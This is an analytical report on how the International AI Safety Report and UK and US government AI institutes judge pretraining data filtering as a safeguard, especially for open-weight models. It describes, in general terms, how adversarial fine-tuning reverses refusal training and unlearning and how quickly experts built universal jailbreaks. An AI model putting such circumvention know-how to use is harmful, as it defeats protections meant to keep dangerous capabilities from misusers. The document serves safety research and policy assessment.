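# How the International AI Safety Report and Government AI Institutes Assess Pretraining Data Filtering

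## Pretraining data filtering and the bodies that assess it

Pretraining data filtering is a method of making an AI model safer by limiting what it learns. Before training starts, the developer removes hazardous material from the training data, such as detailed virology protocols or the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, so that the model never learns it. Most other safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model and try to stop users from accessing it.

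Since 2023, governments have set up two main sources of independent advice on which AI safeguards work. One is the *International AI Safety Report* ("the Report"), a regular review of the research literature. The other is a group of state-run AI safety and security institutes, the largest of which is British. These advisers consider filtering hazardous material out of training data one of the better protections for models that anyone can download, but not enough by itself. Their grounds for this view are harder to judge, because that takes some knowledge of how a filter works and who the advisers are.

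### How a filter works

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the 2026 edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each error slightly adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. Later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests.

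Filtering happens before any of this, while developers collect and clean the raw data. They already filter at that point to remove duplicates and reduce privacy and copyright problems, so removing dangerous knowledge adds another criterion.

The developer first defines the hazard, which is difficult. "Virology" is far too broad, and "instructions for building a weapon" is probably too narrow, because much of what a weapon-maker would need is in ordinary scientific papers. Such material is dual-use knowledge, meaning it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm.

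Next, a program scores every document. The simplest version counts words from a list. This takes little compute, but it flags newspaper stories about outbreaks and misses dangerous protocols that use other words. A classifier, which is a smaller model trained on labelled examples, does better. It gives each document a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer then picks a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. If the threshold later turns out to be wrong, fixing it properly means pretraining again, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

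The same procedure works for biological models, with sequences in place of documents. A protein language model, for example, learns from protein sequences and helps researchers predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Bengio and colleagues count broad predictors of molecular structure, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt them to many tasks.

Any classifier misses some hazardous documents and wrongly flags some harmless ones, and both errors matter. In an invented example, a collection holds 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the share of hazardous documents it catches from 95% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags from 1% to 5%.

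| Invented figures | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless documents removed | 99,900 | 499,500 |
| Hazardous share of everything removed | 8.7% | 1.9% |

Even with an error rate of only 1%, the filter at the higher threshold removes more than ten harmless documents for every hazardous one, because harmless documents are so much more common. Moving to the lower threshold removes another 400 hazardous documents and another 399,600 harmless ones, or about a thousand harmless documents for each hazardous one.

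These losses are a small share of the whole collection, since the stricter filter removes about 5% of it. But they are concentrated in fields like immunology and vaccine research, because a classifier tends to err on documents that resemble hazardous ones. A model could therefore end up noticeably worse at legitimate biology while its French is unaffected.

The effect of the 500 missed documents is harder to judge. The model gains little if they repeat textbook material, but it may gain a lot if one of them is a complete protocol. Error rates don't capture this difference, and they are also hard to measure. Hazardous documents are so rare that a random check of 1,000 documents would find about one, too few to estimate how many the classifier misses. Researchers therefore have to test the trained model. They usually cannot test the dangerous ability itself, so they use proxy evaluations, which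 measure knowledge related to the hazard.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can limit users' access to the model's dangerous knowledge in several ways. It can train the model to refuse, scan requests and answers with separate content filters, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and patch weaknesses as it finds them. Each of these protections sometimes fails, so the company can combine them to keep a single failure from leading to harm. Engineers call this defence in depth.

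Most of that disappears with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A content filter is a separate program, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Refusal training does change the weights, but it mainly affects how the model uses its knowledge rather than removing it. Bengio and colleagues describe how malicious users can reverse this by training the model further on harmful examples, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

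The developer also cannot take the release back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy that somebody else saved. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

If filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, an attacker cannot unlock it and must instead train the model on it, which requires finding suitable data and paying for enough computing. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort, data and computing needed to undo it. The case for filtering open-weight models depends heavily on this resistance, because a filter adds little protection if a few hours of cheap training can restore the missing ability.

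The question has become more pressing as open models have improved. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap may be different in biology, but these results suggest that an ability that first appears in a closed model with safeguards may be available fairly soon afterwards in an open model without them.

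The argument also applies to some extent to closed models, since thieves could steal their weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft.

### The Report and its standing

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the governments present called for a shared base of evidence about advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication, the team also issues shorter Key Updates. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the first two to 15 October and 25 November 2025. The second update, by Bengio and many co-authors (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covers technical safeguards and risk management,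 the heading that includes filtering.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the Report and has final responsibility for it. A team of more than 30 people writes it, and an Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. The United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 nations each nominated a panel member, according to the publication notice by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The nominating countries for the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

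Industry reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own safeguards the report covers. The report's writers decide which comments to accept.

The Report carries less official weight than the list of countries might suggest. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that the Report "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach". A disclaimer adds that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The Report therefore does not show that some thirty governments want developers to filter their data.

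The Report also has close ties to the UK institute. Its administrative secretariat consists of staff from that institute and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. The UK institute also coordinated the interim version. Bengio and colleagues say that the independent writers had full discretion over the content, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But when the Report and the UK institute agree about filtering, they are not entirely separate sources.

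### The institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tests advanced models, briefs officials, and develops and tests ways to reduce AI risks. AISI is not a regulator, and it works with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

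Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the institute was becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the literature uses. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies that September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the new name is consistent with that order.

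NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists among the centre's tasks testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks through voluntary agreements with developers. Its position is weak, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The story also says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials cited in the story, its staff now report informally to the White House. However, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives to someone attempting a task.

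Both bodies belong to an international network of ten members, along with institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the network's output. It completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, and the topics in AISI's *International evaluation best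 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) all concern how to test models: choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. They do not include how developers should choose their training data.

### Synthesis, finding and priority

The International AI Safety Report synthesises published evidence, so its judgement that filtering "shows promise" is about as strong as the experiments it summarises. Citing the Report next to those studies counts the same evidence twice. The 2026 edition covers only research published before December 2025.

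The UK institute's most direct contribution is its own test of filtering in open-weight protein models, published on 26 October 2026. AISI found filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Unlike the Report, the test provides first-hand evidence, but it covers only one type of model, and applying the results to language models requires further argument.

A research priority is weaker evidence than either. It shows that an institute thinks a method is worth studying, perhaps because nobody yet knows whether it works. AISI calls its agenda, published in May 2025, a "snapshot in time" of its priorities. The agenda also leaves out the details of the institute's work on dual-use science, where filtering has its most obvious use, so a gap there is weak evidence of what the institute is working on.

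## What the International AI Safety Report says about filtering

The International AI Safety Report first discussed removing hazardous abilities from AI models in May 2024, and the method it described was applied after training. By February 2026, it described filtering pretraining data as effective against some unwanted abilities and, for open-weight models, ten times as effective as defences added later. Most of its case for filtering in open-weight models rests on one August 2025 study, which the 2026 edition cites in at least six places.

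### Removing knowledge after training

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a short section on removing hazardous capabilities, which covers only one method, machine unlearning. In unlearning, a developer further trains or edits a finished model until it loses a particular ability, such as helping with explosives, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers first proposed the method for privacy and copyright, to remove the influence of data that a model should not have learned from.

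The section sets a demanding standard: ideally, the ability should stay gone even if someone tries to extract the knowledge, asks in another language or fine-tunes the model a little. Bengio added that unlearning often failed to meet this standard and could damage knowledge worth keeping. The standard also suits filtering, although the Report later assessed filtering mainly by its resistance to fine-tuning.

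The same chapter argues that fine-tuning may not fully remove harmful knowledge a model has already picked up, because developers use very little human feedback in fine-tuning compared with the trillions of data points in pretraining. The report says better feedback is unlikely to solve this by itself unless developers rethink how they train leading systems. Filtering pretraining data is one way to do that, but the chapter does not propose it for this purpose. The report does discuss cleaning training data in connection with bias, warning that removing toxic text or private information can change which groups of people the data represents and make a model more biased.

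The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025 with added material on open-weight models. It warned that harmful abilities "can and do resurface" after developers suppress them. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on only ten harmful examples can undo its safeguards. Some researchers had begun to doubt that current ways of building models could ever withstand such failures. The passage refers readers to unlearning for methods of removing harmful abilities.

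Writing for that edition ended on 5 December 2024. The main filtering studies that the report later relied on all date from 2025, too late to influence that edition.

### Filtering "shows promise": November 2025

The first Key Update, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The companies reported tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, none of which helps once a model's weights are public.

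*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) placed filtering first among the training safeguards. It gave filtering one paragraph, under a heading which states that training techniques "can sometimes prevent" harmful capabilities from developing. The paragraph stated that methods that remove harmful knowledge from pretraining data "show promise" and cited three works from 2025: *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues; *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues; and *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. *Deep Ignorance*, the study the Report relies on most, tested whether filtering text on dual-use topics makes a language model harder to tamper with.

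The rest of the paragraph is mostly qualifications. Bengio and colleagues wrote that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They hedged this heavily ("emerging evidence suggests", "may be"), which was reasonable because they cited only one study for each type of harm, *Deep Ignorance* for weapons and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by Li, Chen and colleagues for offensive text. They did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that building a weapon takes many pieces of specialised knowledge, which a filter can target, whereas a model can put together an insult from ordinary language.

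The International AI Safety Report also warned that developers cannot easily remove every harmful document from such large datasets. It cited a 2021 survey by Paullada, Raji and colleagues of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets. The survey supports the general point, but the report's paragraph on this gives no estimate of how much hazardous material a good filter misses.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody fully understands how particular data produces particular abilities. Researchers know that larger and more varied datasets generally make better models, but they know much less about which documents a model needs to learn a given skill. Bengio and colleagues cited a 2025 survey of emergent abilities by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci on this point. This matters for filtering because a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, and might also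 lose useful skills that nobody expected to depend on the deleted material.

The update's last qualification is that making a model safer can make it less useful. Its example is programming skill, which is valuable but could also be used for cyberattacks. The two papers it cites for this trade-off measure the effects of other safeguards. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang, Hu and colleagues, is about safety training for reasoning models, and *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, is about protecting groups of AI agents that work together. So the update gives a reason to expect that filtering makes models less useful, but no measurement of how much. The programming example also suggests that filtering would work poorly for cybersecurity, since a developer could hardly filter out hacking skills without losing much of the model's programming ability.

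Bengio and colleagues returned to filtering in their discussion of open-weight models. They reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and contrasted this with recent evidence, again from *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering "can more robustly prevent misuse". They did not quantify the difference, and they called the technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

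### Two levels of confidence: February 2026

The 2026 edition has more on filtering, across several chapters. The two main passages, in the sections on technical safeguards and open-weight models, differ in confidence.

In the safeguards section, Bengio and colleagues call filtering "an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities". That is firmer than "show promise", but the evidence they cite is mostly older and more general. The references include GLIDE (2022), an image generator by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues; *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured the effects of a dataset's age, coverage, quality and toxicity; and a 2024 paper by Liu, Liang and colleagues on data curation for language models that already have safety training. *Deep Ignorance* is not cited for that sentence. Bengio and colleagues cite it further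 down, for the claim that filtering makes open-weight models more resistant to tampering, and there they return to the weaker phrase "shows promise".

Between these two statements, the report lists more difficulties than in November. Filtering large datasets is expensive, filters make mistakes, and filtering can lower the quality of the remaining data. Multilingual text and cultural biases in deciding what to remove make all of this harder. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on its context.

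Much of the research behind this list is about offensive language. For example, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) supports the point about data quality, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) is one of several works cited on cultural bias. A filter for virology protocols will probably make different mistakes from a filter for insults. The problem of context also applies to hazardous science, because so much of the relevant science is dual-use. The other difficulties are plausible there too, but the cited work gives little idea of how large they would be.

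Bengio and colleagues also changed how they distinguish harms that filtering handles well from those it handles badly. In November they contrasted complex harms with simple ones. In February they wrote that filtering seems to work better on "broad domains of knowledge" than on "narrower behaviours". These distinctions differ, since a method for making one particular virus more transmissible is complex but narrow. A developer following the November wording might expect to succeed by removing only such methods. The February wording suggests that removing a whole field, such as most of virology, would work better, though this would presumably also remove more legitimate biology.

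The new version relies largely on the same evidence as the old one. The one addition is *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which deals with models trained on biological data. Bengio and colleagues cite it on the unfavourable side of the comparison, as an example of narrower behaviours, but don't describe its findings. This treatment is thin, given that the paper is the cited study closest to the protein models that the UK institute tested in October 2026.

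### The tenfold claim

The report's strongest claim about filtering is in the 2026 edition's section on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering can "prevent adversarial fine-tuning 10 times more effectively" than safeguards that developers add later, and that it may also affect beneficial capabilities. Their only source for both statements is *Deep Ignorance*.

The sentence is hard to interpret literally. No safeguard stops people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded, so the figure must describe tamper resistance, and "10 times" could refer to training steps, examples, computing costs or the share of attacks that fail. The International AI Safety Report does not specify which, give a range or name the later defences in the comparison. This section gives a more favourable view of filtering than the safeguards section, which cites the same study only to support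 the claim that filtering shows promise.

The filtering passages in both the November update and the 2026 edition leave out an important limit. According to the abstract of *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models can still use dangerous information when it appears in their context, the text available to a model as it answers. A model that never learned a protocol can still read one that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. This requires no fine-tuning, so resistance to fine-tuning does not prevent it. The abstract gives this limit as the reason for combining filtering with other safeguards.

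The people who produced the study also overlap with those who assessed it. Stephen Casper, its second listed author, belongs to the Report's writing group, and Stella Biderman, the last author, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Casper and O'Brien are also the first two names on the paper that the writers cited in November for calling open-weight safeguards immature. Such overlap is common in a small field and does not show that the assessment is biased. Still, a replication by a separate group would strengthen the case for filtering more than another citation of the same study.

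### Adoption and the evidence gap

The 2026 section on open-weight models lists filtering among several techniques for making models resist tampering, along with new training methods and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues state that major developers are now adopting these techniques, and give the example of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They write that OpenAI used "some of these techniques" and reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

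That sentence does not specify filtering. But in November the writers had cited OpenAI's paper on the risks of open-weight models as a source on removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data, which suggests that filtering was among the techniques. The result is weak evidence for filtering because the model had several protections, and their effects cannot be separated. It also comes from a company's tests of its own product. The Report's reference list marks such sources with an asterisk, but a reader of the main text could easily miss this limitation.

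Bengio and colleagues discuss gpt-oss in a passage on what researchers do not know. They call the real-world effectiveness of protections for open-weight models "a key evidence gap". Testing how well these protections hold up is also difficult, and they cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, on this point. When researchers fail to break a safeguard, they learn only that their own attacks failed. A real attacker may have better data, more computing power or a method the researchers did not try.

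### What changed between editions

The table below shows the main changes. Its evidence column lists the support each edition cited, some of which was already several years old.

| Edition | Position | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Remove hazardous abilities after training, through unlearning | Unlearning methods, which often failed | Unlearning "can help" |
| January 2025 | Abilities that developers suppress may return | Ten examples can undo GPT-3.5's safeguards | Harmful abilities "can and do resurface" |
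| October 2025 (First Key Update) | Covers capabilities and risks | Developers could not rule out help with biological weapons | Safeguards are the subject of the next update |
| November 2025 (Second Key Update) | Keep hazardous knowledge out through filtering | Filtering studies from 2025 | Filtering methods "show promise" |
| February 2026 | Filter, particularly for open-weight models | Same main study, one added study of biology models, and older work on toxic text and images | "Effective" against some abilities; "10 times more effectively" than later defences |

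The evidence changed most between January and November 2025, when researchers published the first studies that Bengio and colleagues cite on filtering as a defence against tampering. It changed much less between November and February. The tenfold figure given in February comes from a study that Bengio and colleagues had already cited three times in November, when they wrote only that filtering was more robust. Little new research supports the change from "show promise" to "effective" either, since the references that can be dated come from 2022 and 2024. The clearest addition is the study of biology models by Wei and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a case where filtering seems to work less well. The wording therefore became more favourable to filtering over those three months, although the new evidence was, if anything, slightly unfavourable.

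### Filtering as one layer among several

The Report has recommended defence in depth since its interim edition and has never presented filtering as sufficient by itself. Bengio described the idea in 2024 with the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. He wrote that the layers should be "independent and overlapping".

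The November 2025 version has four slices: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience. Filtering belongs to the training slice. The 2026 edition lists 17 technical safeguards in three groups, and data curation comes first among the six that make the model itself safer. However, the edition's standard example of layering omits data curation. It combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitors, which is roughly what a company can do when it runs the model on its own servers.

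Suppose a model has three safeguards, each of which independently stops nine in ten attempts at misuse. Only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If the model's weights are public and two of the safeguards are separate programs, someone who downloads the model can leave those two out, and one attempt in ten then succeeds.

Adding more safeguards inside the weights helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because the safeguards are not independent. Filtering, unlearning and refusal training all shape the same weights, which an attacker changes by fine-tuning the model. Training on virology papers with question-and-answer examples, for instance, could restore missing knowledge and weaken refusals at the same time. Separate layers can also fail together, since sophisticated attackers can defeat several safeguards with attacks designed to break each one, as Bengio and colleagues noted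 in November.

For open-weight models, the more independent protections are outside the model. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release and releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Hosting sites can also remove versions that people have modified for harmful purposes. Beyond the AI industry, they list screening DNA orders, checking who is buying, detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics, although they found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against risks from AI. Unlike safeguards built into the weights, DNA screening can catch a dangerous order whichever model the buyer used and however much the buyer fine-tuned it.

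## Filtering in the research plans of government AI institutes

The International AI Safety Report can assess only safeguards that somebody has already studied, whereas a government institute can study one itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied filtering in 2025. Its statement of research plans from March of that year did not mention filtering, but by the end of August AISI considered it one of the most important techniques for open-weight models. In December it called the evidence "early". The institutes' joint international work is mostly about how to test models, so it shows little about what the other institutes think of filtering.

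### An open question in early 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's March 2025 statement, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, does not mention filtering. The institute warned that the gap between what AI could do and the available protections was growing fast. It listed open-weight models as one of three challenges in countering misuse, and wrote that once a model's weights are public, most kinds of safeguard become largely infeasible and the rest become much harder. It suggested new research into ways to prevent misuse or help society withstand it, which could include filtering but also many other methods. The statement discusses training data only in connection with data poisoning, in which attackers plant material in the data to influence the finished model.

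Two months later, AISI mentioned filtering twice in its research agenda. In a list of defences to improve, it asked for unlearning or filtering methods that remove one narrow harmful ability without weakening others. In its plans for open-weight models, it said it was studying methods such as unlearning and filtering to learn "whether feasible solutions exist".

AISI had asked for the removal of a narrow ability, which looks harder in hindsight. A filter removes whole documents, and a document that teaches one dangerous technique usually teaches a good deal of ordinary science too. Studies from later in 2025 had more success removing knowledge of entire fields, and the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that filtering suits broad domains better than narrow behaviours.

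### Two of the most important techniques

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its strongest endorsement of pretraining data filtering in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published on 29 August 2025 after several developers had released powerful open-weight reasoning models that summer. The document covers eleven techniques in three groups. Model-based techniques change the model itself, for example by curating its training data, fine-tuning it to resist tampering, or marking its weights so that people can trace copies. Scaffolding-based techniques are separate tools, such as content filters. Procedural techniques govern how a developer tests and releases a model, for instance by releasing it in stages.

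A table in the post rates the techniques. AISI describes the ratings as the best guess of technical researchers on its safeguards team, so they are expert opinion rather than results from a common test. AISI considered training data curation and full-access audits to be two of the most important techniques. Curation reduces the risk of releasing a model, and full-access audits measure that risk before the developer decides whether to release it. AISI added that future research could change this view.

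Data filtering and full-access audits belong together. In an ordinary test, evaluators send a model questions and read its answers. This might show that a filtered model knows little virology, but not how easily someone could teach it the subject. In a full-access audit, evaluators have the weights and can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The UK AI Security Institute called such worst-case testing a crucial step for open-weight releases. Without it, a developer could remove the obvious documents and report low scores on a virology test, but not know whether the safeguard would withstand fine-tuning.

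Filtering also ranked highly because most of the alternatives were weak. According to AISI, an attacker could undo existing tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Users can easily switch off scaffolding, though it still helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Tracing copies of a model helps investigators but does not stop anyone from using them. Keeping a dangerous model's weights private is a strong defence, but it gives up the benefits of openness, and AISI called open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open research. A developer who has decided to publish a model therefore has few ways to make the model itself safer, and filtering could be the best of these even if it does not work very well.

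The main evidence came from *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind the tenfold figure, which AISI had carried out with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. AISI disclosed its role and also cited a similar result from Anthropic, but it was still ranking a technique that it had just helped to test. Its wording was also not always careful. The main text reports no "significant performance costs", but the caption to a chart of the same research makes the stronger claim "without side effects".

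The caption also fits poorly with the difficulties that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) admitted elsewhere in the post: cost, filtering errors and lower data quality. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering some harmful content from pretraining data, but AISI noted that the details of their methods, tests and results were not public, so their experience could not show how serious these problems are.

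Outsiders cannot judge a filter that a developer hasn't described. In response to this lack of information, AISI also wrote an example checklist of questions that could summarise how a developer manages the risks of an open-weight release. The checklist is only an example, so developers don't have to fill it in.

### Three open problems

The August post named three unsolved problems in data curation. They overlap with those in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which covers sixteen technical challenges, three of them about training data. The paper develops AISI's thinking but is not an outside check on it, since four of its 22 authors list the UK institute as an affiliation. Another author, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the Report.

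One open problem is how the contents of training data give rise to harmful abilities. The Report also noted this gap in November 2025. Because language models can combine facts from many documents, Casper and colleagues ask whether a dangerous ability could develop from individually harmless documents that a filter rightly kept. If so, even a perfect classifier would not be enough to prevent it.

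Experiments on small models can show how a particular skill develops, but Casper and colleagues think the most useful work would test realistic filters on leading models. They want to know how much innocuous data a model needs before it learns something dangerous, how good that data must be, and how both change as models grow. Such experiments are expensive because each version of the filter requires its own pretraining run.

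Another problem is whether developers can teach models false information about harmful topics. Filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge, which an attacker may notice and try to fill. A model that has learned a plausible but wrong procedure would instead give the attacker confident answers that do not work. AISI listed this idea under data curation. Casper and colleagues place it under training algorithms, because current methods alter an existing model, either by editing particular weights or by fine-tuning it on false statements.

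Neither method is reliable yet. A model may repeat the false claim when a question resembles its training examples but give the true answer when someone rephrases it. Facts also depend on each other. If a developer teaches a model the wrong boiling point for a chemical, the model's answers about storing, transporting and purifying the chemical should change too, or the contradiction may reveal that the boiling point is false. Casper and colleagues add that these methods are hard to scale up and can interfere with other changes to the model. Teaching a model false information also creates a risk that leaving it ignorant does not, because a legitimate scientist could receive a wrong answer and act on it.

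The remaining problem is that failing a virology test doesn't show whether a model never learned the subject or still holds the knowledge in its weights but no longer expresses it. Unlearning often seems to suppress knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has repeatedly reversed unlearning within a few dozen steps. Such a fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

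Researchers can compare models that lack knowledge because their training data was filtered with models that have unlearned it. Casper and colleagues suggest studying how the two differ internally and then designing unlearning methods that make a finished model resemble one that never saw the material. A developer could then fix a gap in its filter without pretraining again. This may be impossible, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there could be fundamental limits to what further training can remove from a finished model.

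### What the 2026 paper adds

One of the three data problems Casper and colleagues discuss is how filtering's effectiveness varies between types of harm. They conclude that removing entire fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but removing data on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, or on niche scientific topics does not. Their conclusion closely matches the Report's February 2026 view and draws on much of the same research. Hacking remains an open question because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

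The Report cites OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss in support of filtering, but Casper and colleagues cite it as an example of filtering's limitations, because OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They infer that success may depend on how a developer builds the filter. This is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

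The paper also identifies scale as a data problem. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed, but it removed many harmless documents.

Larger models may also need stricter filters. Some models learn more than others from the same amount of text, so a larger model might learn much from a handful of documents the filter missed, even if a small model would learn almost nothing from them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens. If it does, a developer could not assume that an error rate acceptable in a small experiment would be acceptable in a leading model.

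Casper and colleagues treat a filtered model's ability to look things up as a separate challenge, because models increasingly come with search tools. AISI's August post did not discuss this. They think a filtered model's ignorance may still offer some protection, since human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped a model from using hazardous text supplied to it, but attackers could undo them.

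The most serious doubt about AISI's ranking comes from the paper's discussion of how to test for tampering. Models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning in some studies, but Casper and colleagues point out that running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Making a safeguard ten times harder to undo achieves little if an attacker's costs rise only from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars.

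In that case, filtering would have to protect a model mainly by making attackers collect suitable training data, and the paper leaves open whether this is much of an obstacle. It may not be, since a filter for web data removes documents that were already public. But many attackers lack the expertise to find the right papers, recognise the useful ones and turn them into good training material. An experiment that gives its attackers a ready-made dataset does not measure how difficult these steps are.

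Casper and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with developers' own tests. Researchers who propose tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. These results are about safeguards added after pretraining, and filtering may resist attacks better. But the builders of a filter are also tempted to stop attacking it too early, which is a good reason for AISI to want audits as well as filters.

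### More cautious by December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed filtering again in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), four months after its August post. In a single sentence in the safeguards chapter, AISI mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but writes that it "remains unclear how targeted and effective this technique can be in practice". The only study it cites for this is *Deep Ignorance*, which was also the main support for the August ranking.

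The two statements are compatible, since the August one compared filtering with other options and the December one addressed how well it works. But someone who read only the August post would probably be overconfident. Overall, the institute judged in December that progress in defending open-weight models had been limited, even in exploratory academic work.

AISI's experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed model. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's refusals that works for many harmful requests. The difference in time provides little evidence about filtering, because a jailbreak gives access to knowledge that a model already has. A well-filtered model might comply with a harmful request after being jailbroken but give an answer with little useful content.

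The UK AI Security Institute also argued more broadly that strong safeguards on the most capable models mainly give society time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers become able to build one, and it gets harder to ensure that all of them safeguard it. The same limit applies to filtering, which protects only the models whose developers use it. Once someone publishes an equally capable model trained without filtering, attackers can use that model instead of trying to break the filtered one.

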